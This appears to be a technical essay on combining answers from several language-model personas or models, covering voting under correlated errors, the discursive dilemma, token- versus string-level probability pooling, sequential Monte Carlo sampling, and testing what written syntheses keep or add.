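With more than two options, a plurality vote can succeed even when voters are right less than half the time. Suppose 30% of answers are right and the rest are spread evenly over seven wrong options, at 10% each. A large independent panel will then almost certainly pick the right answer. But if 40% of answers go to one tempting wrong option, the panel will almost certainly pick that one. This is a danger with language models, since the models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* mostly chose the same wrong option when they were wrong.

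The margin of a vote also matters. If voters are independent and each is right with probability p, a majority that wins by d votes is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{d}}$$

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 voters who are each right 70% of the time. Their vote is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when it splits 8 to 6. A 2-to-0 vote by such voters is just as reliable as the 8-to-6 split, because opposing votes cancel out.

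### What shared errors cost

Personas of one model violate the independence condition. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models, which judged whether claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers were correct. In their simplest model, each voter's judgment comes from a hidden score with a part that all voters share and a part of its own. The *latent correlation* ρ is the shared part's proportion of the variance. Even with infinitely many voters, the majority is still wrong with probability

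$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and p is again the accuracy of one voter.

Li and Hai estimated an average latent correlation of about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families, and a median of 1.00 between repeated samples from one model. The table assumes that each voter is right 80% of the time. It uses their formula, and the same statistical model for smaller panels.

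| Voters | Independent | Latent correlation 0.6 | Latent correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 83.0% | 80.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 84.9% | 80.0% |
| Infinitely many | 100% | 86.1% | 80.0% |

In the middle column, the first two extra voters add 3 points, and all the voters after the ninth add 1.2 points combined. For these voters, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an ordinary error correlation of about 0.37, close to the 0.39 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

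The limit exists because some questions mislead most of the panel. With independent voters, the share of right votes in a large panel settles near 80% on every question. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that with correlated voters, this share varies between questions no matter how large the panel is. In the middle column, the standard deviation of the share never falls below 24 points, so on some questions fewer than half the votes are right.

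Dietrich and List (2026) prove a version of the jury theorem that allows for misleading questions in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*. Larger groups still do better if people are more often competent than misled, but accuracy no longer approaches 100%. Suppose voters are right 80% of the time on 90% of questions, and 20% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. One voter is right 74% of the time, and a panel of nine is right 88% of the time. No panel can do better than 90%, because a large one is nearly always wrong on the misleading questions.

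A panel's vote can be much less accurate than it would be if the members made independent errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine judges classified the relationship between two sentences, and their vote was right 72.0% of the time. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, and the best single judge reached 71.8%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone.

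A designer can use questions with known answers to measure how often each persona is right, simulate independent votes at those rates, and compare the simulated majority's accuracy with the real majority's. A large gap means extra personas add little. Weighting the votes doesn't fix this, since the stable weighting methods in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* closed at most 11% of the gap.

### How much to trust a unanimous vote

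Unanimity identifies the easier questions, but the shared answer can still be wrong. In *MOSAIC*, Mitra, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a router that picks three of six small models for each question according to their skills. On 2,100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the three models agreed on 960, and their shared answer was right 82.9% of the time. The full system, in which another model reads the three responses and writes the final answer, was right on 63.2% of all questions, which works out to about 47% on those where the three models did not all agree.

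A unanimous answer was much more reliable than a disputed one, but it was still wrong about one time in six. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options. If three independent models were each right only half the time and spread their errors evenly over nine wrong options, a unanimous answer would be right about 99% of the time. Most of the unanimous mistakes must therefore come from errors the models share.

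The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. Independent judges would have been wrong on about one unanimous item in 5,000. Some of these mistakes may reflect ambiguous sentences, because the right answer was whichever one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. But ambiguity can't explain all of them, because even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

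Unanimity can still save money. Mitra and colleagues skipped the final model whenever the three experts agreed, which avoided 37% to 48% of calls to that model on three benchmarks. Accuracy changed by −0.04 to +1.00 percentage points. Before treating unanimity as a guarantee of correctness, a designer should measure how often unanimous answers are right on similar questions.

### Thirty-one readers of the same stories

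*Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) tested voting among 31 personas. Each persona read a story and decided which of two other stories was more similar to it. Eighteen personas were "practitioners" with a professional way of reading, such as a literary critic or a psychoanalyst. The other 13 were lay people, including a taxi driver, a football player and a pirate. Each persona ran on three open-weight models, giving 93 votes per question.

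On 200 development questions, single votes were right 66.0% of the time. Accuracy rose to 75.2% as the ensembles grew, levelling off at around 30 members. Much of this gain came from outvoting the weakest model, gpt-oss-20b. A single persona on Gemma 3 27B, the strongest of the three models, was right 71.9% of the time.

The table shows the results for each model. The last column is the share of the vote's mistakes in which at least one persona had the right answer.

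| Model | Single persona | Vote of 31 | At least one persona right | Right answer available when the vote was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 69.1% | 74.0% | 99.1% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9% | 74.4% | 97.2% | 89% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 57.0% | 60.1% | 99.8% | 99% |

With only two options, 31 coin flips would almost always include a right answer, so finding one among the personas' answers doesn't show that the panel could answer the question and only the vote got it wrong. The weakest model most often had at least one correct persona because its personas disagreed the most. The vote's errors are more interesting when a large minority was right. On Qwen3-14B, at least ten personas had the right answer on 84.5% of the questions, about 10 points more than the vote got right. Checking the personas' arguments might recover some of the questions the vote got wrong.

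The practitioners were slightly less accurate individually than the lay people, but their vote was slightly more accurate (76.0% compared with 75.3%). The practitioners' errors were also less correlated (0.39 compared with 0.46). By the formula for the effective number of perspectives, the 18 practitioners were worth about 2.4 independent voters and the 13 lay people about 2.0. The difference in vote accuracy is one or two questions out of 200, so it is weak evidence that detailed professional personas make better panels.

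Upravitelev and colleagues also searched for the best panel of eight personas. There are nearly 7.9 million ways to choose eight from 31, so some will do well by luck. The winning panel scored 82.0% in cross-validation on the development questions but only 70.5% on 400 new ones. The vote of all the personas scored 70.25% on the new questions, one fewer correct answer than the panel.

### When half is the wrong threshold

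A majority vote treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If approving a faulty program is much more harmful than rejecting a good one, a system should require more than half of the votes to approve it. Li and Hai tested this by setting the threshold based on the harm from each kind of mistake and the voters' error rates. On new questions, this reduced the average loss by 12.9% compared with majority voting. Also accounting for correlations between voters increased the reduction to 15.7%, so most of the benefit came from considering the harm from each kind of mistake.

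*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) shows the trade-off using differently prompted versions of one model to identify members of the public in recordings of city council meetings. A majority vote of three versions was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any of them alone. When the system labelled a speaker as public only if two versions agreed, up to 93.0% of those labels were correct. When it accepted the label from either of two versions, it found up to 85.4% of the public speakers. Someone who wants to miss as few public speakers as possible would accept either version's label.

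A threshold can also make the output unstable. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, repeating the same prompt 12 times produced vote counts close to the threshold whenever the model was unsure, so the verdict flipped between runs. Using 12 different prompts gave more stable verdicts. A designer can measure this instability by running the whole vote twice and counting how many answers change.

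### The discursive dilemma

Votes on connected questions can contradict one another even when each persona's answers are consistent. Suppose three personas assess a legal claim. Statement p is that the parties had a valid contract, and q is that the defendant broke it. The defendant is liable only if both are true.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Persona 2 | yes | no | no |
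| Persona 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |
| Average, with yes as 1 and no as 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The majority accepts that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it, but rejects liability. This is the *discursive dilemma*, or doctrinal paradox. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) credits List and Pettit with turning it into a general impossibility theorem, which founded the field of judgment aggregation.

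Averaging the same answers as probabilities causes no contradiction. The averages match the beliefs of someone who gives each persona's view of the case a probability of one third. There was a contract under two of the three views, the defendant broke it under two, and both are true under only one.

The dilemma would become rare in large panels if the jury theorem's conditions held, because the majority would be right about each statement and correct answers don't contradict each other. A designer can't count on this when personas share errors.

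### Why only a dictator remains

*Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* explains the difference between the last two rows of the table with a single theorem. It uses two axioms:

- **Eventwise independence:** this now covers yes/no answers as well as probabilities.
- **Agreement about conditionals:** for yes/no answers, if no persona accepts B while rejecting A, then the panel doesn't either. The version for probabilities requires that if every persona could be certain of A given B, the panel could be too.

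The theorem applies when three or more statements are inconsistent together but consistent if any one is removed. In the legal example, these statements are "p", "q" and "not both". The theorem also requires that the rule accept every profile of consistent answers and always return a complete and consistent result.

For probabilities, only linear pools satisfy both axioms. The same is true for yes/no answers if "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, but the result must also be 0 or 1. Suppose Persona 1 says yes to p and all the others say no. The weighted average is then Persona 1's weight, so that weight must be 0 or 1. The same applies to every other persona. Since the weights sum to one, one persona has all the weight and the rule is a dictatorship.

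The axiom about conditionals is stronger than ordinary unanimity, and the theorem needs this extra strength for the legal example. A rule that accepts a statement only if every persona accepts it is always consistent here, treats the personas equally and preserves unanimous answers. With the three personas above, it rejects p, q and liability. But each persona accepts at least one of p and q, so all three agree that if there was no contract, there was a breach. The panel's answers contradict that agreement. In practice, the rule is also strongly biased towards "no", because a single dissenting persona can block any statement.

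Dietrich and List's 2026 paper extends the problem beyond yes/no answers. In its example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its gross domestic product (GDP), which is the product of the other two. Each expert's numbers are consistent, but the average output per worker times the average number of workers gives 3,090 billion euros, while the average of the GDP estimates is about 3,016 billion. The medians are inconsistent too. Averaging probabilities avoids this contradiction because their consistency conditions involve sums, whereas GDP is a product.

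### Voting on the premises

One solution is to vote only on the premises, p and q, and derive the conclusion from the results. In the legal example, both premises pass, so the defendant is liable. The answers are always consistent, and the system can explain the conclusion by pointing to the premises. Similarly, a panel can average its estimates of output per worker and of the number of workers, then multiply the averages to estimate GDP.

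The result depends on which statements count as premises. If the panel votes on p and on "p and q", it accepts that there was a contract but rejects liability, which implies that the defendant did not break the contract. The verdict reverses even though each persona's answers stay the same. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized Part two*, acknowledge that no purely formal test determines which statements are basic. They also note that the dictatorship result returns for yes/no answers if the premises are themselves logically connected in similar ways.

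A premise vote can even overrule a unanimous conclusion. Suppose three personas assess a loan application, and any one of three faults is enough to refuse it. Each persona finds a different fault, so all three would refuse. But two of the three reject each fault, so the premise vote approves the loan. Dietrich and List's 2014 paper defends ignoring such a consensus as "spurious" because the individuals don't agree on the reasons. That defence is convincing if the two personas who didn't find a given fault had checked for it properly, but not if each persona saw only part of the file, because the vote then discards three separate warnings.

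### Voting on the conclusion

The panel can instead vote only on liability, and reject it by two votes to one. But then it can't give reasons for its decision, because a majority accepts each condition for liability.

Voting on the conclusion can also be less accurate. Suppose personas are independent and right 70% of the time on each premise, and both premises are true. Each persona accepts both with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. This is below one half, so by the jury theorem, adding personas makes the vote on the conclusion less accurate.

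| Both premises true | 3 personas | 31 personas |
|---|---|---|
| Premise vote right | 61% | 98% |
| Conclusion vote right | 49% | 46% |

The advantage reverses when only one premise is true, which makes "no" the right answer. With three personas, the conclusion vote is right 89% of the time and the premise vote 83%. A conclusion vote suits a system that should say "yes" only with strong support, while a premise vote is better at finding true conclusions that depend on several conditions.

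### Collecting probabilities and deciding at the end

The third solution is to ask each persona for probabilities, pool them, and decide only at the end. This keeps information that a vote discards, since a vote counts a persona at 55% and one at 99% equally as "yes".

The dilemma can return when the pooled probabilities are turned into yes/no answers. In *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments*, Ivanovska and Slavkovik (2019) describe rules that do this by accepting every statement whose pooled probability is above a cut-off. With a cut-off just above one half, the averages of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 produce the same contradiction as the majority vote.

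A higher cut-off prevents this. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) uses the same idea for votes, with a cut-off that depends on k, the size of the largest inconsistent set of statements that becomes consistent if any one is removed. In the legal example, k is 3. If a panel accepts a statement only when more than (k − 1)/k of the votes support it, here two thirds, then fewer than a third of the personas reject each accepted statement. So for any three accepted statements, at least one persona accepts them all. Since every persona is consistent, the three statements must be too. The same calculation works for pooled probabilities.

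The drawback is that the panel may give no answer. In the legal example, p, q and "not both" each have a probability of exactly two thirds, so the panel accepts none of them. The higher k is, the more often this will happen.

For most persona systems, it is better to apply a cut-off only to the statement the decision depends on and leave the others as probabilities. The cut-off depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes is. If missing a valid claim is four times as bad as pursuing an invalid one, the system should pursue the claim whenever the probability of liability is above 20%, so an average of one third is enough. The personas' probabilities then need to be calibrated, which a simple vote doesn't require.

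A designer who has to publish yes/no answers to several connected questions should check every set of outputs for contradictions. Computing both the premise vote and the conclusion vote from the stored answers also helps. If the two often differ, the published answer often depends on which vote is used, so the designer should choose between them before seeing the results.

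## Combining whole texts

Nobody can average two paragraphs of advice. But a language model gives every possible text a probability, and a designer can pool those probabilities. The model writes one *token*, a word or word fragment, at a time, so the probability of a complete text, or *string*, is a product:

$$p(y) = p(y_1)\,p(y_2\mid y_1)\cdots p(y_T\mid y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

Token-level pooling combines the personas' probabilities for the next token, draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats. String-level pooling combines their probabilities for complete texts. Most systems pool at the token level because it is much easier, but the two methods give different results, even when the pooling rule is a plain average.

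### Averaging token by token

Suppose a text has two tokens. The first is a recommendation, "a" or "b", and the second is a reason, "x" or "y", where "x" supports "a" and "y" supports "b". Persona 1 writes "a" with probability 0.9 and then "x" with probability 0.9. Persona 2 does each with probability 0.1. The two personas have equal weight.

| Text | Persona 1 | Persona 2 | Average over strings | Average token by token |
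|---|---|---|---|---|
| ax | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| ay | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| bx | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| by | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Each persona alone gives a reason that doesn't fit its recommendation 18% of the time. Averaging over whole strings gives the same rate, but averaging token by token raises it to 50%. In longer outputs, token-by-token averaging produces texts that begin like one persona and end like another.

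The two averages agree in general only if the designer updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each token. If the text starts with "a", Persona 1 is nine times as likely to have written it, so the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. The next token is then "x" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and "ax" has probability 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41.

A simpler way to sample from the string-level linear pool is to pick one persona at random, with probability equal to its weight, and have it write the whole text. This method is exact and doesn't require access to token probabilities.

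### Multiplying token by token

The logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian, so it doesn't need new weights after each token. But it gives different results if outcomes are merged before pooling, and the probability of a next token merges all the texts that continue with it.

Suppose one prompt asks for a favourite physicist and another for a favourite author. For both prompts, the answer begins with "a" 60% of the time and is otherwise "Carl Sagan". After "a", the physicist prompt continues with "German scientist" 90% of the time and "Russian novelist" 10% of the time, and the author prompt does the reverse. Token-level pooling gives "Carl Sagan" a probability of 0.40, because the prompts agree on the first word. String-level pooling gives each text beginning with "a" a score of √(0.54 × 0.06) = 0.18 and "Carl Sagan" a score of 0.40, which becomes a probability of 0.53 after rescaling. The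 token-level rule starts with "a" too often because it pools the first word without accounting for the prompts' disagreement about what comes next.

The same thing happens when a single model's probabilities are multiplied by themselves. Suppose a model starts with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and that A has ten equally likely continuations while B has only one. Squaring the token probabilities and rescaling at each step gives A 69%. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts gives B 82%, because each text that starts with A has a probability of only 0.06. Many systems sharpen a model's output by lowering its *temperature*, which raises each token's probability to a power. As *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) points out, this doesn't sample from the sharpened distribution over whole texts. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) gives the correct next-token probability,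 but it includes a sum over every possible continuation, which no computer can calculate for texts of realistic length.

String-level products can also penalize an answer for having many wordings. If the ten continuations of A all express the same answer, A loses only because its probability is split among them.

### A family of rules from minimum to maximum

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, place the linear and logarithmic pools in one family, the *generalized means*:

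$$P(x) = c\left(\sum_k w_k\,P_k(x)^{\tau}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

Setting τ = 1 gives the linear pool, and letting τ approach 0 gives the logarithmic pool. The result approaches the smallest of the reports when τ is very negative and the largest when τ is very large. The table applies the family to the two personas from the first section. The first persona gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second gave them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

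| τ | Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Minimum | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 0 | Logarithmic pool | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 1 | Linear pool | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | Quadratic mean | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| ∞ | Maximum | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

The probability of B, which both personas find fairly plausible, falls from 0.50 to 0.21 as τ rises. Chan and colleagues call the rules with τ ≤ 0 consensus-seeking, because a text gets probability zero if any persona gives it probability zero. The rules with τ > 0 are coverage-seeking, because a text stays possible as long as at least one persona gives it a nonzero probability.

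Each rule is also the best compromise under some measure of distance. Chan and colleagues use the α-divergences,

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,P_k) = \frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\left(1-\sum_x P(x)^{\alpha}P_k(x)^{1-\alpha}\right)$$

and look for the distribution P with the smallest weighted sum of divergences from the personas. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the derivative of that sum has to be the same for every text at the minimum. This means that P(x)^(α−1) Σ wₖPₖ(x)^(1−α) is constant, and solving for P(x) gives the generalized mean with τ = 1 − α.

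The linear and logarithmic pools both minimize the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the pool and the personas, but in opposite directions. The divergence of q from p is the average extra log score for forecasting q when the outcomes come from p. The linear pool minimizes it when the texts come from the personas. This makes it the best forecast of what a randomly chosen persona will write, so it suits a designer who wants to show the range of views. The logarithmic pool minimizes it when the texts come from the pool. This favours texts to which no persona gives a much lower probability than the pool does, so it suits a designer who wants a text that all the personas could have written.

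### Sequential Monte Carlo

*Sequential Monte Carlo* draws texts approximately from a string-level pool by writing several drafts at once and keeping a weight for each. For the logarithmic pool, it works as follows:

1. Start with M empty drafts of equal weight.
2. For each draft, get every persona's probabilities for the next token, take their weighted geometric averages, rescale these to sum to one, and draw a token.
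3. Multiply the draft's weight by the sum of the averages before rescaling. The sum is 1 if the personas agree on the next token and less than 1 if they don't.
4. If a few drafts hold most of the weight, draw M drafts from the current set in proportion to their weights, and give the new set equal weights.
5. Continue until every draft is complete, then return one at random in proportion to its weight.

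In the physicist example, about six in ten drafts start with "a". The geometric averages for the next word are 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 0.6, so these drafts keep only 60% of their weight. "Carl Sagan" drafts keep all of theirs. The total weight falls to 0.76, so the "Carl Sagan" share rises from 0.40 to 0.40/0.76, or 0.53, as it should.

With a single draft, the weights have no effect and the method is ordinary token-level pooling. As the number of drafts, M, grows, the results approach the string-level pool. For the other generalized means, the algorithm applies the rule to the probability of the whole draft so far instead of the next token alone. If two models divide text into tokens differently, the algorithm works byte by byte.

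Chan and colleagues compared string-level and token-level products using GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They generated 200 completions with the token-level product, scored each completion with both products, and compared the scores with the completions' probabilities under the explicit prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". Those probabilities had a correlation of 0.958 with the string-level scores and 0.090 with the token-level scores. The token-level product gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan".

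The contrast is probably exaggerated, because the search picked completions with high token-level scores. That leaves little variation in those scores, which lowers their correlation with anything else. The string-level correlation is still impressive, because it shows that multiplying two prompts can have nearly the same effect as asking for both things at once.

### When pooled texts beat the best perspective

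A text drawn from the string-level linear pool can't be right more often, on average, than a text from the best member. Let r(x) be 1 if text x is right and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\sum_x P(x)\,r(x) = \sum_k w_k\sum_x P_k(x)\,r(x) \le \max_k \sum_x P_k(x)\,r(x)$$

The middle expression is the weighted average of the personas' accuracies, so it can't exceed the accuracy of the best persona. It is also the expected accuracy from picking a persona at random, with probability equal to its weight, and letting it write.

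This limit applies to texts drawn at random, not to the most common answer, so a vote can still beat its best member.

Consensus-seeking rules have no such limit. Suppose two personas each split their probability evenly between the right answer and a mistake, but their mistakes differ. The linear pool is right half the time, and the logarithmic pool is always right. If both personas make the same mistake, the logarithmic pool has no advantage.

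Chan and colleagues tested four rules on three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4). Each rule combined two prompts for the same model, using ten drafts. The tasks were sorting words, writing database queries, producing data in a required format (JSON), school mathematics, and multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three models.

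| Task | Better prompt alone | Minimum | Logarithmic | Linear | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 25.6 | 29.4 | 28.5 | 24.8 | 23.5 |
| Database queries | 42.6 | 44.9 | 44.6 | 41.8 | 40.8 |
| JSON | 89.9 | 91.2 | 90.5 | 89.5 | 88.6 |
| School mathematics | 57.9 | 61.3 | 62.8 | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU | 69.6 | 68.4 | 67.5 | 65.3 | 64.0 |

The minimum scored higher than the linear pool in all 15 combinations of task and model, but it beat the better prompt in only nine. In school mathematics, the logarithmic pool raised Phi-4 from 15.4% to 33.1% but lowered Qwen from 84.8% to 77.2%, because Qwen's other prompt reached only 66.8%.

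MMLU is the clear exception, as no rule beat the better prompt for any model. Chan and colleagues suggest pooling helps most when both prompts sometimes get the same question right, and little when one already succeeds or both fail. But the comparison assumes the designer knows which prompt is better. Picking a prompt at random would average 66.6% on MMLU, less than the minimum's 68.4%.

Some of the gain comes from working with whole strings. For Phi-4 on word sorting, the logarithmic pool scored 26.2% when applied token by token, the same as the better prompt, and 28.5% when applied to whole strings with ten drafts. Redrawing the drafts (step 4) made almost no difference, so a designer can skip that step at this scale. More accurate sampling usually improved results for the minimum and the logarithmic pool, but not for the linear pool or the maximum.

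The method is slow. For Llama on the JSON task, one answer took 0.33 seconds with the model alone, 1.93 seconds with token-level pooling and 4.62 seconds with ten drafts. Combining different models byte by byte took 76 to 155 seconds. All five tasks have answers that a program can check, so the results are weak evidence about essays or advice, where a text acceptable to every persona may be bland.

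### Grouping answers by meaning

String-level pooling also requires token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. A designer can instead draw several answers from each perspective, group those that mean the same thing, and pool over the groups. Grouping also keeps an answer from being penalized because it can be worded in many ways. If two personas both recommend waiting 60% of the time but phrase it differently, a string-level logarithmic pool can give acting a higher probability than waiting. Pooling over groups restores waiting to 60%.

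*CUSP* (Yu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) combines answers from several models that answer questions about images. Each model gives ten answers, and another model groups them by meaning if they are free-form. The share of a model's answers in each group becomes that model's probability for that meaning. The system then averages the models' probabilities with equal weights and returns one answer from the largest group.

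The pooled distribution also shows what kind of uncertainty there is. Its *entropy*, a measure of spread in bits, is exactly the average entropy of the individual models plus a term for the conflict between them, the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$H\!\left(\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k P_k\right) = \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k H(P_k) + D_{JS}(P_1,\dots,P_K)$$

If two personas each answer "wait" half the time and "act" half the time, their pooled distribution has an entropy of 1 bit, which comes entirely from their individual uncertainty. If one always answers "wait" and the other always answers "act", the pooled distribution is the same, but all of its entropy comes from conflict between the personas. In the second case, the reader should probably see both answers.

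Yu and colleagues compared the pooled answer with two alternatives in every possible group of two or more models.

| Models | Average single model | Pool over meanings | Majority vote | Answer of the most consistent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small | 66.3% | 79.3% | 71.9% | 78.5% |
| Six large | 88.4% | 94.0% | 91.5% | 89.1% |
| Six commercial | 71.0% | 79.7% | 74.0% | 71.6% |

The vote counts only each model's most common answer, while the pool also uses how often the model gave it. Some of the gap arises because the comparison includes pairs of models, whose votes tie whenever they disagree. The questions also came with fixed options, so a program could group the answers without judging their meaning. There is less evidence for grouping free-form text. In a test with 100 questions, three models described an image for another model, which then answered. Passing on one description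 from the largest group scored 15 points higher than passing on all three in the first round, and 1 and 3 points higher in the next two.

With free-form answers, the way they are grouped can decide which one wins. If three groups hold 40%, 30% and 30% of the pooled probability, the first wins, but if the last two are really the same advice, that advice should win with 60%. Before relying on the result, it is worth regrouping the same answers with a stricter and a looser definition of "same meaning" to check whether the winner depends on the definition.

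Long texts rarely agree on everything, so combining them means grouping individual claims. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) tried this on film reviews. A model first recorded each critic's opinion of seven aspects, such as plot and pacing. A formula then chose the overall verdict with the smallest total distance from the critics' opinions, and a model only put that verdict into words. They compared the results with summaries a model wrote directly from all the reviews. GPT-4.1 rated how well the summaries showed disagreement, from 1 to 10.

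| Model that writes the summary | Directly from the reviews | From the pooled opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

Pooling first improved the two Llama models' poor results, made little difference to the Qwen models and made GPT-5 worse. Aghaebe and colleagues emphasize how stable the method is across models, but the GPT-5 result matters more to a designer with a strong model. The formula may also discard disagreement. If it simply adds up the distances and treats each aspect separately, the closest verdict is the majority vote on each aspect. Giving the writing model the shares, such as "70% of critics liked the plot", would preserve more dissent.

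### Selecting a text or writing a new one

Selecting one of the texts ensures that the output contains nothing new, but loses anything found only in the others. In a *synthesis*, a model reads all the texts and writes a new one, which can combine their content. In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on 500 mathematics problems, using eight answers per problem from one small model.

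The synthesis usually agreed with the majority vote. It gave a different answer on 4.8% of problems for Qwen 3 4B and 7.4% for Gemma 3 4B, and was right in 86% and 82% of those cases. On about 1% of problems, it was right although all eight answers were wrong, which no selection rule can achieve. It typically did this by combining correct steps from different attempts.

Another try alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. Qwen got 80% right when it saw only one earlier answer, compared with 79% for that answer alone. It got 85% right when it saw all eight, compared with 81% for the majority vote. Synthesis also beat every selection method on a set of health questions with no single right answer, although the oldest model, Llama 3.1 8B, gained less.

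Combining answers from strong models can give only a small gain over the best single model. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 answer 100 research questions. Grok 4.6 then organized the claims in the three answers, and a second call to Grok wrote the final answer from those notes. Another model scored the answers against detailed lists of criteria. The synthesis scored 70.98, well above GPT (64.81) and Gemini (62.65) but about level with Claude (70.52). Selecting the best of the three answers for every question would have scored 72.35, but that requires already knowing the scores.

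The criteria also show what the synthesis kept from the answers. The table compares the two-step procedure with a single call that synthesizes the answers directly.

| Answers that met the criterion | Criteria | Two-step synthesis met it | One-call synthesis met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,585 | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| Two | 582 | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| One | 419 | 51.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 933 | 2.3% | 2.4% |

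Both versions kept nearly everything the three answers shared and lost about half of what only one of them contained. This is a serious loss if the designer included a persona because it notices what the others miss. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found a similar pattern in summaries of 1,000 people's opinions, where every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions.

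It isn't clear that the extra step helps. The two-step answers were longer on average (4,746 words compared with 4,101), which gives them more room to meet criteria. They scored 1.87 points higher overall, but 1.69 points lower on the 68 questions where the reported version of Grok was the same for both procedures. The notes still let a reviewer see where a point was dropped. In a question about insurance for journalists, two of the three answers got full marks for saying whether the budget was enough, while the synthesis got one mark out of four because it repeatedly said this was uncertain.

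### Testing what a synthesis keeps and adds

The pooling axioms concern probabilities, but several have counterparts for texts. The table shows which ones a method guarantees and which a designer has to test. Here, "pooling by meaning" refers to returning one existing text from the largest group.

| Property | Pooling by meaning | Selecting one text | Written synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps what every perspective said | guaranteed | guaranteed | test |
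| Adds nothing that no perspective said | guaranteed | guaranteed | test |
| Keeps what only one perspective said | only if its text wins | only if its text wins | test |
| The order of the texts doesn't matter | test the grouping | test if a model selects | test |
| An extra copy of one text doesn't matter | not with equal weights | test if a model selects | test |

The order of the texts does affect the accuracy of models that merge them. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave a summarizing model five answers to each question. On difficult mathematics problems, it was right 52.4% of the time when the most accurate models' answers came last and 50.0% when they came first. With the answers in random order, telling it how accurate each model was raised its accuracy from 40.1% to 44.8% on exam questions but lowered it from 79.8% to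 77.4% on questions about cause and effect.

Combining the best individual texts doesn't always produce the best output. With another summarizing model, Zhang and colleagues found that five answers from the most accurate model gave 35% accuracy on the mathematics problems, while all 40 available answers gave 66%. But adding a weak answer can lower accuracy, so a designer should test the whole set, not only each answer.

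To test what a synthesis keeps and adds, the designer can proceed as follows:

1. Have a model split every perspective's text into single claims, keeping conditions such as "if the contract is valid" attached.
2. Do the same with the synthesis, and match the claims by meaning. Check a sample of the matches by hand.
3. Calculate the share of the claims made by all perspectives that appear in the synthesis, and the same share for claims made by only one.
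4. Calculate the share of the synthesis's claims that no perspective made.
5. Repeat the synthesis with the texts in a different order, and with several copies of a single text. With identical copies, any new claim comes from the writing model.

Step 4 needs its own count, because Wu and colleagues' figure of 2.3% includes only additions called for in the criteria. It would exclude an invented statistic that wasn't in any criterion. Low error rates also add up in long texts. If 2% of claims are unsupported and the errors are independent, a synthesis with 40 claims has a 55% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim.

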